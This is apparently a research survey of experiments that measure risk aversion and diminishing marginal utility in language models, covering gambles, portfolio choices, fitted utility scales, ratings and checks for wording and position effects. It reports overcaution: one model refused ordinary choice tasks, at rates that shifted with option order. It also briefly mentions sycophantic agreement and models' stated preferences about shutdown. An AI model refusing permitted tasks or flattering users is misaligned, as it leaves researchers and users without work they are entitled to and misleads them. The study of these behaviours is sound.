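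Some models cited diminishing marginal utility when they explained their choices. In one scenario, the model managed a pension fund for teachers and chose between a sure annual return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year for a decade. Gemini 3.8 Flash defended one cautious answer by saying that "money exhibits sharply diminishing marginal utility", since a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them. In another run, it chose the gamble because the sure return was too low to fund the pensions.

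In two replies, Claude Opus 5 reached opposite conclusions about the same sure return of 5%. In the first, it took the sure return, arguing that a coefficient of about 5 was appropriate for a pension fund. In the second, it took the gamble, arguing that it was worth 5.9% a year even with a coefficient of 10. But that calculation applied the coefficient to one year's growth, when the fund would be stuck with a single outcome for ten years. Over the whole decade, even a coefficient of 5 makes the gamble worth only about 3.7% a year. The model could describe a curved utility function in detail, but its decision depended on how it did the calculation. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that such explanations may not reflect what produced a choice.

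### Portfolio choices in a single token

The portfolio study by Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion in every model it tested. They gave twelve models pairs of investments, each with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely returns vary), both in percentage points. The model had to answer with a single letter. They assumed that it valued each investment at

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

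where a positive β means risk aversion. Their estimates of β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, a nearly fourfold difference, although rewording the prompt cut the Ministral estimate by more than half.

Suppose one investment has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 35%. An agent following the formula should choose the safer one if β is above 0.0049. On these estimates, Qwen should usually take the riskier investment and Ministral the safer one. If the portfolio is the investor's entire wealth, β corresponds to a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 200β for returns near zero. The models' coefficients would then run from about 0.6 to 2.3, similar to the range implied by the frontier models' choices in the high-stakes gambles.

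The formula comes from quadratic utility, u(x) = x − βx², where x is the return. Marginal utility is then 1 − 2βx, so if β is positive, it falls by the same amount with every extra percentage point. Fitting the formula to the data can determine how steep this decline is, but not whether marginal utility falls evenly or drops quickly and then levels off, as it does with logarithmic utility. The formula also implies that an investor becomes more averse to a gamble of a given size as returns accumulate, regardless of the model's choices.

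For high values of β, the line has the odd implication that gains beyond a certain point make the investor worse off. With Ministral's estimate, marginal utility reaches zero at a return of about 44%. Some investments in the experiment had an expected return of 18% and a standard deviation of 55%, so returns above 44% would have been quite common. β is more safely interpreted as a measure of how strongly a model avoids variability than of how quickly money loses value. The prompts gave only the mean and standard deviation of each investment, so the choices could not reveal much more.

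*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) takes a less restrictive approach, fitting many kinds of utility function, including linear, power and quadratic ones. It uses a function to describe a model's attitude to risk only if that function predicts the model's choices well. This guards against a badly chosen curve, but it does not separate curvature from a dislike of risk, because two different functions can predict the same choices.

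The single-letter format also limits what the estimates can show. Buchanan and Foster chose it because it let them read preferences directly from the logits of open-weight models, and they describe the result as the preference a model has before it reasons. For four models, they also allowed written reasoning before the answer:

| Model | β with a one-token answer | β with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
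| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0065 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0097 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0031 | 0.0039 |

Reasoning nearly halved the estimate for two models and raised it by about a quarter for the others. It also changed the order, with Gemma replacing Ministral as the most risk-averse. None of the twelve models in the main study reasons before answering, so their risk aversion is weak evidence about current models that do. Mikaelson and colleagues also found that early GPT models were closer to risk-neutral when they could write out their reasoning. Buchanan and Foster showed that fine-tuning can move a model to a chosen value of β, so even a well-measured coefficient may not be permanent.

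### Newer models and unchanged holdings

Mikaelson and colleagues excluded a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, from their analysis because it refused too many requests. It refused every request to choose for itself, even when the tokens had no stated use, and in one condition it refused a third of the bare gambles. A refusal doesn't show whether a model prefers the sure amount or the gamble, so counting refusals as caution would have produced a misleading utility curve. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) covers a much broader group of 54 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It combines surveys, dilemmas and lotteries, some with very large prizes.

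Testing larger prizes is not a substitute for testing larger holdings. The stakes experiment increased the prize without stating the model's existing holdings, so the discount at $10 million could reflect diminishing marginal utility or just the size of the number in the prompt.

Keeping the gamble the same and changing the model's stated wealth would be more informative. Suppose the gamble is an even chance of $5,000 or $15,000. An agent with logarithmic utility and no other money would accept a sure amount as much as 13% below the gamble's $10,000 average. If the agent already has $10,000, this discount drops to 6%, and with $100,000 it drops to about 1%. An agent with linear utility and a fixed dislike of risk would accept the same discount in all three cases, and so would a model that ignores its stated wealth and treats every gamble as if it had no other money.

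## Stated preferences and ratings over different quantities

Experimenters can ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, without using gambles. Each answer ranks only those two outcomes, but researchers can fit a numerical utility scale to thousands of answers. If the outcomes include different amounts of the same good, the scale shows whether each extra unit adds less utility than the one before.

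### Fitting a scale to pairwise answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which they would prefer. A model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, because some models fall back on one letter when they have no clear preference. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. Averaging the two orders gives a 50–50 split, which the researchers treat as indifference. When the sum was $1,000, GPT-4o chose the car in both orders, and when it was $10,000, it chose the money in both.

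They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and assumes that at each choice the agent draws a utility for both outcomes at random and picks the higher one. The chance that it picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals 50% at 0, 69% at 0.5, 84% at 1 and 98% at 2. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted percentages match the observed ones.

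Suppose the square root in the formula is always 1, and an agent picks a horse over a kayak 84% of the time and the kayak over a coffee mug 69% of the time. The horse's utility is then 1 unit above the kayak's and 1.5 above the mug's, so the agent should pick the horse over the mug 93% of the time. Researchers can check such predictions against answers they did not use in the fit. Mazeika and colleagues' fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out preferences, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random.

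The distances on this scale therefore depend on how consistently the agent chooses. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that preferences between sure outcomes fix utility only up to an increasing transformation, an objection made long ago by Pareto and by Hicks and Allen. The Thurstonian model estimates distances by assuming a particular kind of noise, but a different kind could produce the same flattening. Suppose an agent values every unit equally, but its impression of any amount has a standard error of half that amount. It will choose 2 units over 1, 20 over 10, and 200 over 100 about 81% of the time in each case. An agent with logarithmic utility and a constant error of 0.5 will choose the larger amount about 84% of the time in all three cases. The fitted variances could in principle distinguish these agents, but with 20 answers per pair, a single answer changes the observed share by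 five percentage points.

### The logarithmic curve behind the exchange rates

To compare goods, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be lives saved in a given country or years of healthy life for a named person. They estimated a utility for each quantity separately, then fitted a curve to the results for each good:

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b.

This is Bernoulli's logarithmic formula again, so any good with a positive a obeys the law of diminishing marginal utility by construction.

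The researchers estimated the utilities before fitting the curve, so its shape is not purely an assumption. For GPT-4o, the curve closely matched the estimated utilities of 0.1 to 10 years of healthy life for 13 recipients, including Joe Biden, Beyoncé and the model itself. If the estimates had risen in a straight line, the match would have been visibly poor for recipients whose utility changed a lot. This is evidence that, on GPT-4o's fitted scale, each additional year adds less utility than the one before over that range.

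The evidence for a logarithmic shape is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues did not compare the logarithmic curve with others, and they excluded any recipient for whom its mean squared error exceeded 0.05. That cutoff is lenient when utility changes little. With amounts evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, even linear utility would pass if it rose by less than about 1.8 units between 0.1 and 10 years. Utilities in the published plot span about 4 units, and over that range a power curve with an exponent of 0.2 would still pass, with an error of about 0.02. Mazeika and colleagues thus assume diminishing marginal utility for every good to compute exchange rates, but the published fit supports that assumption mainly for one model and one kind of good.

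The assumption affects the exchange rates. If two goods have the same slope a, one unit of the good with the higher b is worth exp(gap/a) units of the other, where the gap is the difference between their values of b. A gap of 0.5 gives a rate of 1.8 to 1 if a is 0.87, but 3.2 to 1 if a is half as large. With a flatter curve, the same difference in utility therefore produces a higher exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues' best-known result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If the slopes are equal, the difference in utility between one Japanese life and one American life is the same as the difference between ten lives and one life in the same country.

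These exchange rates can change a lot with the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad ordering of outcomes stayed the same, but the median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. On a logarithmic curve, that equals the change in utility from one unit to about two and a half.

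A prompt that offers "10 years" of healthy life also doesn't state how many years the recipient already has, and Mazeika and colleagues note that each model can assume its own starting point. A curve over N therefore describes gains of different sizes rather than different total holdings, which is the same limitation as with the larger prizes in the lottery experiments.

### Whether more is better, and in which format

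In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested a more basic requirement, that a model should choose an outcome at least as often when the outcome has more of what makes it desirable. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from weakest to strongest, and compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. Across 16 model configurations, models never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one in 59.5% of cases on average. The test is strict, because a drop of one answer in twenty counts as a failure. A rising curve still described most results well, and when the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time.

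These results don't test the law of diminishing marginal utility, because Ajayi and colleagues left out most outcomes that could improve only in quantity. They also left out books, films and games, since more time spent on them brings diminishing returns. But the results suggest caution about inferring curvature from individual points on a fitted scale, because the models sometimes chose a stronger version of an outcome less often than a weaker one.

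The format of the question can matter more than the model. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and loss of memory, in five formats that included pairwise choice and a direct request for an exchange rate. Five models gave enough usable answers for the main analysis. Of the variation between these models' preferences, 87.6% depended on the format and only 12.4% was common to all formats. None of the outcomes were different amounts of the same good, so the study doesn't show whether a curve over quantities would be more consistent across formats.

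A follow-up to *Utility Engineering*, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), extends the method from hypothetical states of the world to a model's own interactions. Its main results score kinds of interaction relative to a zero point that separates good experiences from bad. Coding scores +0.70, tedious tasks −0.33 and attempts to bypass the model's safety training −1.63. To test for diminishing marginal utility, a researcher would have to compare different amounts of the same interaction, such as one coding session and ten. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a critical review, reports that utilities read from the models' internal activations predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted to the choices themselves (82.9% against 84.6%). This makes it less likely that the preferences exist only in the output text, but the way a model represents numbers could still distort a utility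 read from its activations.

### How winning a few pounds would feel

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy), how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12. They fitted power curves, in which the rating is proportional to the amount raised to an exponent ρ. An exponent of 1 gives a straight line, and a lower one means that each extra pound changes the rating less. All nine post-trained models gave strongly curved ratings when they rated each amount in a separate prompt.

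Marks and Vollberg then let two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, compare amounts. In one condition the models could see their earlier ratings, and in another they rated every amount in a single list:

| Source of the exponent | Exponent ρ | Rating of £12 relative to £0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings, nine models | 0.01 to 0.37 | 1.04 to 4.5 times as strong |
| Earlier ratings visible, two models | 0.34 to 0.56 | 4 to 10 times |
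| All amounts in one list, two models | 0.87 to 0.98 | 35 to 55 times |
| Standard estimate from human choices | 0.88 | 37 times |

The amounts were the same throughout, so a fixed valuation of money cannot explain both the first row and the third. A long numbered list could itself encourage a model to spread its ratings evenly, but the second condition kept the one-at-a-time format and still made the curves straighter. The pattern recurred when Marks and Vollberg replaced the bets with percentage changes in a share price, with exponents of 0.26–0.43 in the first condition, 0.52–0.68 in the second and 0.98–0.99 in the third.

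In the separate ratings, eight of the nine models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses, whereas people in a similar experiment rated the two about equally. Llama 3.1 405B, an older base model with no post-training, had an exponent of about 0.07 and favoured gains too. The curvature therefore probably comes at least partly from pretraining text, though the researchers treat this result as preliminary because they used slightly different prompts.

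The models were less cautious in choosing between gambles and sure amounts than they would have been if their separate ratings measured the utility that guides choice. With an exponent of 0.2, an even chance of £10 or nothing would be worth only about £0.31, and with 0.37, the highest in the study, about £1.54. Yet five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher average payoff and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower one. Most models preferred the sure amount when the averages were equal, which could reflect slight risk aversion or just a rule for breaking ties.

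Marks and Vollberg also tried to predict each choice from the model's own ratings, but the ratings did not reliably predict choices better than the monetary amounts did. The one partial exception was Kimi K2.5 when it could see its earlier answers. Its ratings then predicted choices better than a single utility curve fitted to all the simulated participants, but not better than separate curves fitted to each participant. Choices agreed better with the nearly linear ratings from the list, perhaps because both a choice and a list present amounts side by side.

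### Bounded scales and compressed numbers

A rating scale with a maximum can produce diminishing ratings regardless of how much the model values the good. Suppose a model gives 4 points per pound on a scale that ends at 50. It can rate £12 at 48, but £13 would need 52. A model that sees the full list of amounts knows that £12 is the largest and can rate them all in proportion, but a model that sees only one amount has to leave room for larger ones or run into the limit. Gemini 3 Flash seems to have run into the limit. Its ratings for gains of £0.20 to £2 averaged 76% of the maximum, and it gave gains of £6 to £12 almost the full 50 points.

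The scale's upper limit can't explain Gemini's ratings of losses, though, because they averaged only 19% of the maximum for small losses and 51% for large ones. The large losses were about nine times the small ones on average, but their ratings were only 2.7 times as strong. Several models also gave small gains nearly the maximum rating, which they wouldn't have done if they were reserving the top of the scale for larger sums. The ratings seem to reflect whether an outcome is good more than how good it is.

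Pairwise choices have a similar limit. If a model picks one outcome 20 times out of 20, the utility gap between the two could be 2 units or 10. The researcher can estimate large gaps only by adding up smaller ones, so the shape of the estimated curve depends on which comparisons are close enough to produce mixed answers.

The model may also compress the numbers themselves. In human perception, Weber's law holds that the smallest noticeable difference grows in proportion to the starting amount, so people can tell 10 from 20 more easily than 110 from 120. Some psychologists have proposed that people represent numbers on a roughly logarithmic line. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) and *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) investigate whether language models do something similar. Both papers cite an earlier study reporting that models encode the value of numbers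 linearly, and another reporting that they instead encode numbers digit by digit in base 10.

Compression, in which equal gaps seem smaller between larger numbers, could produce the curve in *Utility Engineering* even if an agent cares equally about every unit. With logarithmic utility, going from 100 lives saved to 101 adds about a seventieth as much as going from one to two. That would be a strange moral view, but it is quite natural for 100 and 101 to seem closer together than one and two. If a model's answers showed the same curvature for lives, money and something it has no reason to value, such as grains of sand, that would be one sign of compression.

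Marks and Vollberg's results count against fixed compression. If the two models could use only a compressed version of each amount, their ratings should have stayed curved when they saw the whole list, and their choices should not have followed average payoffs so closely. The models had the information they needed to respond almost linearly, but whether they used it depended on the question. Compression may therefore affect quick, isolated judgements much more than comparisons or calculations.

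### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether fitted utilities influence how well models perform. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models over policies and over numbers of lives saved across religions, animal species and countries. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each pair of texts, one prompt promised an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other promised one from the bottom third. Three language-model judges compared the texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

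| Comparison | Share of decided comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome or low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort or no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Instructions to make an effort produced a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the difference.

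One objection is that a model may have no reason to limit its effort. It would then do its best for a mildly attractive outcome as well as for a very attractive one, and equal quality would be weak evidence about its preferences. But such a model should still write better when something good is at stake than when nothing is, and Zhou and Ackerman found no such improvement. It also should not need an instruction to try harder.

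It is harder to know whether the models believed that the funding depended on their work. They wrote worse texts in the harmful condition, which shows that the promised outcome could affect their writing. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that post-training had probably taught the models to avoid, so a model might have written worse simply because the topic was alarming, even if it did not believe that the competition would decide any funding.

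The fitted utilities have some predictive value. Mazeika and colleagues found that when asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which preferences predicted models' donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Together, these results suggest that a fitted utility is a fairly good summary of what a model will say it prefers, and sometimes of what it will recommend, but it is poor evidence that the model will work harder to get a preferred outcome.

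This is a problem for testing diminishing marginal utility by how much effort a model puts in for each extra unit of a good. If the quality of a model's work is the same for outcomes near the top and bottom of its own ranking, it will probably also be the same for the first and the hundredth unit. Steady quality would not show that utility is linear, because the model might not be working for the good at all. An experimenter would first need to find a reward that changes how much work the model does, then see whether its effect shrinks as the model gets more of it.

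## Experiments that change the wording and keep the payoffs

When a model gives up less for each additional unit of a good, the wording of the offer may be the cause. Researchers can test this by describing the same payoffs differently and checking whether the pattern remains. They have reworded shopping trips, gambles and division games, and some models' choices changed a great deal.

### Simulated shoppers

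Some early work used models as stand-ins for customers. Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2023), in *GPT for Market Research*, described a customer with an annual income of $70,000 who could buy Colgate toothpaste for between $2 and $6, Crest for $4, or neither. An early GPT model then completed the customer's answer about what they had bought. The researchers found that a higher income made the simulated customer less sensitive to price.

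The result fits Marshall's example of two clerks, in which a shilling matters less to the one with the higher income. If the marginal utility of a dollar is inversely proportional to income, doubling a customer's income halves the effect of any price difference on the log odds. A customer who chose the cheaper of two equally good tubes 88% of the time would then choose it only 73% of the time. The evidence for diminishing marginal utility from the goods themselves is weaker. A summary of the GPT-3 version of the work, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025), *Using GPT for Market Research*, lists declining marginal utility among its realistic results, but slides by Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2024) report only "minimal evidence" of it.

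In 2023 Gui and Toubia objected to this kind of experiment because when a prompt changes one detail, the model will infer other changes. If the prompt doubles a customer's income, the model may also infer that the customer lives in a more expensive city, uses a different shop and cares more about brands. Randomly assigning people to two groups evens out such differences on average, but changing a prompt does not, because the model fills in whatever the text leaves out.

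Stating how many items someone already has raises the same problem. Someone with forty apples is more likely than someone with four to own an orchard or to have fruit that is about to spoil. A model that made either inference would give up less for another apple, even if it valued every usable apple equally. The drop would be derived diminishing value, but it would come from circumstances the experimenter never mentioned.

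According to Cook and colleagues, Gui and Toubia's remedy is to "unblind" the model by telling it what the experiment varies. The model then has less to infer, but if it learns that only its holdings differ between versions, it may recognise a test of the law of diminishing marginal utility and answer as the law predicts. An experimenter could instead say that a computer chose the number of apples at random, and give their market price and shelf life, without mentioning any other version.

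The models in those 2023 papers are long out of date, but later research gives no reason to drop the objection. Brand, Israeli and Ngwe recommend using models to supplement human surveys, not replace them, in *Using LLMs for Market Research* (2023, revised October 2025). Fine-tuning on earlier survey data gave the most reliable gains, but they found no similar improvement for new product categories or for differences between customer segments. Rich and poor customers are two such segments, so a model's account of how income changes choices deserves particular caution.

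*Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) used models to predict how much money people would want for giving up various goods. Detailed information about each person, beyond demographics, made the predictions significantly more accurate, while changing the prompting strategy helped only slightly. This fits Gui and Toubia's argument, since a fuller description leaves less for the model to infer. But even perfect predictions of how much people value goods would not show that the model has diminishing utility of its own.

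### A division game disguised as a currency trade

Cook and colleagues tested whether models respond to a game's payoffs or to its familiar description. In their version of the dictator game, player A offers player B a share of a pot of money. If B accepts, they split the pot as proposed, and if B refuses, A keeps it all. Player A should offer nothing if it wants only money, but most of the models offered close to half.

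The researchers then described the same payoffs as a currency trade. A trader with a position worth $100,000 can offer it to a buyer at a discount. The trader receives the discounted price if the buyer accepts, and otherwise sells at the market rate for the full $100,000. The models' offers moved towards zero, and those of the two Llama 4 models fell all the way to zero.

Part of the explanation seems to be that Phi 4 and Gemma 3 were recalling the better-known ultimatum game, in which a refusal leaves both players with nothing. In the game tested here, player A lost nothing if the offer was refused, so there was no need to make an acceptable one. Phi 4 nevertheless justified offering 40% by citing game theory, where "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted", which is a finding about the ultimatum game. Gemma 3 offered nothing, but its explanation made the same mistake because it expected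 the other player to take something rather than nothing.

The law of diminishing marginal utility is at least as familiar as the ultimatum game, so recall could also explain a falling curve. An experimenter can make recall less likely by avoiding textbook goods, such as slices of pizza, and words such as "utility" and "satisfaction". Even "you already have forty" is a hint, because "already" suggests that forty may be enough.

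However, rewording a game can change more than whether the model recognises it. The trader owns the currency, whereas nobody has a clear claim to the pot before player A divides it. A fair-minded agent could reasonably share the pot and keep its own property, so the lower offers don't prove that the generosity in the original game was only recall. The same doubt would apply if diminishing marginal utility disappeared under a new description.

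The model's offers also depended on its role in the game. Mistral Small 3.1 suggested offering about 1% of the pot when it advised player A. It offered about 16% when the prompt addressed it directly as a player, and about 44% when the prompt described the game in the third person and then asked it to play as A. The size of the pot made no practical difference to the share offered. Cook and colleagues count this as evidence of consistent preferences, but a model that always offered half the pot would also pass that test.

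### Describing the decision-maker

Experimenters can also change a model's choices by describing the person it should imitate. Cook and colleagues gave seven models detailed profiles of 60 fictional Americans. Differences between the profiles explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but no more than 6% of the variation in any other model's. Gemma 3 had offered nothing without a profile, so almost any description of a person made it more generous.

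Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, found that describing the decision-maker can change a model's preferences without making its choices less coherent. They first had four models divide 100 points between two accounts in 25 rounds, with different exchange rates each time. They used a standard score for how closely the choices fit some utility function, where 1 is a perfect fit. GPT-4o averaged 1.000 when only its own payoff was at stake. Describing the decision-maker's age, sex, education, ethnicity or occupation made no significant difference to any model's score.

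The same descriptions often changed what the models chose in games about sharing, cooperation and risk. Choices differed significantly from those made without a description in 35.7% of comparisons, and in 48.3% when the description was of an occupation. A model can therefore make different but perfectly consistent choices depending on whether it is given a description of a cautious librarian or a bold entrepreneur. A good consistency score shows that a utility function fits the choices, but not that the same function would fit without the description.

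Wang, Yao and colleagues recommend leaving out personal descriptions unless they are the subject of the study. This helps, but a model may still infer a character from the setting. If the prompt describes a shop, for example, the model may choose as a customer buying for an ordinary household would, and such a customer has little use for a fortieth tube of toothpaste.

### Rewording a single gamble

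Mikaelson and colleagues ran a much larger rewording test on the choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing. They report 37 structural variants, which rephrase the prompt, but their appendix lists only 31, including the original. Some make the instructions sound like a legal contract, a drill sergeant or a detective novel. Others give the odds as "5 in 10 times" or put the options in a table. There are also 31 semantic variants, including the original. The rest add a sentence such as "It is a Tuesday" or a claim that most people take the sure amount.

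They also changed the response format and the order of the options, and presented the eleven sure amounts either together or one at a time. This table gives the results for four models, in tokens:

| Source of variation | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one prompt | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.034 |
| Structural variants | 0.860 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 |
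| Semantic variants | 0.907 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Order of the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure amounts together or apart | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0 | 0.022 |

The first row gives a standard deviation and the others give the largest gap between certainty equivalents, so a higher number means less stability. Mikaelson and colleagues write that Opus 5 is "substantially more stable than the other models", but by their own definitions it is the least stable of the four. The true range for the structural and semantic variants may be wider than the table shows, because those two rows leave out the 20% of variants with the most variance.

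Presenting the sure amounts together instead of separately changed Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens, more than the 1.12-token difference between its choices for itself and for a person. The comparison between recipients is still valid, because Mikaelson and colleagues used the same format for both. But Opus 5's attitude to the gamble has no single value independent of the format.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more stable because they are more likely to choose by calculating expected value, which is the same in a legal contract as in a detective novel. Older GPT models were also closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together, which makes the calculation easier. Among choices that maximised expected value, the share of GPT replies that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

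This kind of stability can be a problem, because nine of the semantic variants concern what the tokens are worth or whether they matter. In one, the tokens convert to computing credits, in another they are useless, and in a third the experimenter will add them up across rounds. An agent with diminishing utility might well respond to some of these. At least three of the nine are in the table, yet they barely affected three of the models. Those models may have judged the tokens' value only by their number.

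Some versions make a structural change by adding the sentence "YOUR goal is to maximize YOUR Tokens". Mikaelson and colleagues count this as a rewording with the same information, but it tells the model what to value, and a model that obeys it will probably value every token equally. In a scenario about agricultural policy, most of the instability came from adding a similar goal. Experimenters testing whether a model's utility is linear should therefore compare prompts with and without such a sentence rather than average over them.

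Response format also affected the models' choices in the games that Wang, Yao and colleagues used. Replacing open answers with a list of 21 options changed those choices significantly in 55% of comparisons. Asking a model for the most it would pay may therefore give a different curve from asking it to pick from a list of prices.

### Correcting for position

Brand and colleagues noticed that their simulated shopper tended to choose whichever product came first. Buchanan and Foster measured this tendency in twelve models by offering pairs of identical portfolios, labelled A and B. A neutral model would have a 50% chance of choosing either label. Llama 3.1 8B came closest, with an average score equivalent to a split of about 58 to 42. Several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the same label almost every time.

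To remove the bias, they presented every pair in both orders. Suppose that a model's preference for a portfolio adds D to the log odds of choosing it, and that being first adds α. The log odds of choosing the first option are then α + D when the portfolio is first and α − D when it is second. Half the difference between these is D, and half their sum is α. The correction works even if position matters more for some pairs than for others, as long as it has the same effect in both orders of a given pair.

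Averaging the percentages instead can hide diminishing marginal utility. Suppose that an agent's log odds of accepting an offer, without any position effect, fall from 2 to 1 as its holdings grow, and that α is 4:

| | Small holdings | Large holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance without position bias | 88% | 73% |
| Acceptance when "accept" is first | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Acceptance when "accept" is second | 12% | 5% |
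| Average of the two orders | 56% | 52% |

The average falls by only four percentage points, although the underlying preference has weakened by half. Log odds would show the full change. Estimating them requires either the model's logits or many answers, because a researcher who sees ten acceptances out of ten can't tell whether the acceptance rate is 99.8% or 99.3%. It would help to change the price so that the model sometimes declines in both orders.

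Buchanan and Foster conclude in their main text that position matters only between identical portfolios, where the choice has no consequences, but their appendix contradicts this. For seven open-weight models, they counted how often a model chose the same position in both orders, meaning that position decided the answer. This never happened when one portfolio was clearly better, but it did in 14% of ordinary trade-offs between risk and return and in 42% of pairs that their formula rated equally good. Offers close to an agent's reservation price are near-ties of this kind, and they are also the most useful for measuring that price.

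Reasoning before answering did not remove the position effect in the four small models tested. Dividing that effect by the effect of one percentage point of expected return expresses it in points of return. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first was worth about 4.5 points when the model answered with a single letter and 14 points when it reasoned first. The figure also rose for Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, while Qwen3-8B switched to favouring the second option.

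Even presenting both orders can fail if the model refuses to answer in one of them. In a scenario about how many decisions an AI system could make without human review, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when Mikaelson and colleagues put the gamble first, but only 1% when they put the sure amount first. Discarding the refusals would leave answers almost entirely from one order.

### Agreement and extra options

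A model may have a habit of favouring "yes", much as position bias leads it to favour the first option. Cook and colleagues note that training on human approval can teach assistants to tell users what they want to hear. If the user makes the offer, accepting it may seem more agreeable than declining. In half of the trials, an experimenter can ask the model whether it accepts the offer, and in the other half whether it declines, then combine the log odds as in the correction for position.

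A constant tendency to say yes raises the log odds of acceptance equally at every level of holdings. It makes the model's reservation price look too high, but it can't make that price appear to fall as holdings grow. A fall can appear if the tendency changes with the wording. For instance, if a prompt emphasises how much the model has, a model that tends to give the answer users seem to expect may decline because the emphasis suggests that the user expects it to.

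Extra options can also distort choices. Buchanan and Foster tested this by adding a clearly inferior third portfolio to a choice between two. On their scale, a score of 1 means that the odds between the original two stayed the same. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.12. For a single pair, a score of 0.12 would mean a change large enough to turn an even split into about 94 to 6.

The number of options could affect a test of holdings because a richer agent often has more of them. An agent with forty coins can afford bids that an agent with four cannot. If the experimenter lists every affordable bid, the longer menu could change the agent's choice between the same two bids, even if another coin is worth as much to it at forty coins as at four. The experimenter can avoid this by listing the same number of options at every level of holdings.

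### Which checks to use, and what a pass leaves open

These artefacts need different checks, and each check leaves at least one other explanation:

| Possible artefact | Check | What could still cause the fall |
|---|---|---|
| A stated goal | Remove the goal, then try a different one | A goal that the model infers from the task |
| A familiar good | Use an invented good with the same stated use | The model treats it like a good it knows |
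| A described person | Remove the description, or test several people with the same holdings | The model imagines a typical person |
| Inferred circumstances | Fix the price, storage and shelf life, and draw holdings at random | The model ignores or doubts these statements |
| Option order | Use both orders and combine the log odds | A bias that differs between the two orders |
| A habit of agreeing | Ask about accepting and about declining | A preference for leaving things as they are |
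| Recall of the law | Disguise the task, and add a version where later units earn more | The model recognises the disguised task |

The last check changes the payoffs as well as the wording. If each additional unit earns more points than the one before, an agent that pursues points should usually give up more to get it. A model that still gives up less for each additional unit may be repeating the law of diminishing marginal utility instead of responding to the payoffs.

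All of these checks should test whether the wording changes the effect of holdings, but none of the rewording studies also varied holdings. If, as holdings grow, acceptance falls from 73% to 50% under one wording and from 95% to 88% under another, the log odds drop by about 1 in both cases, so the second wording makes the model more likely to accept but doesn't change the effect of holdings. If acceptance under the second wording instead stayed at 95%, the effect of holdings would depend on the wording.

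A fall in measured marginal utility that persists under every rewording could still come from a fixed rule. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices hardly changed across dozens of versions of the token gamble, but it became more cautious when the prizes reached millions of dollars, so its stable choices in the first test didn't establish that it would maximise expected value in others.

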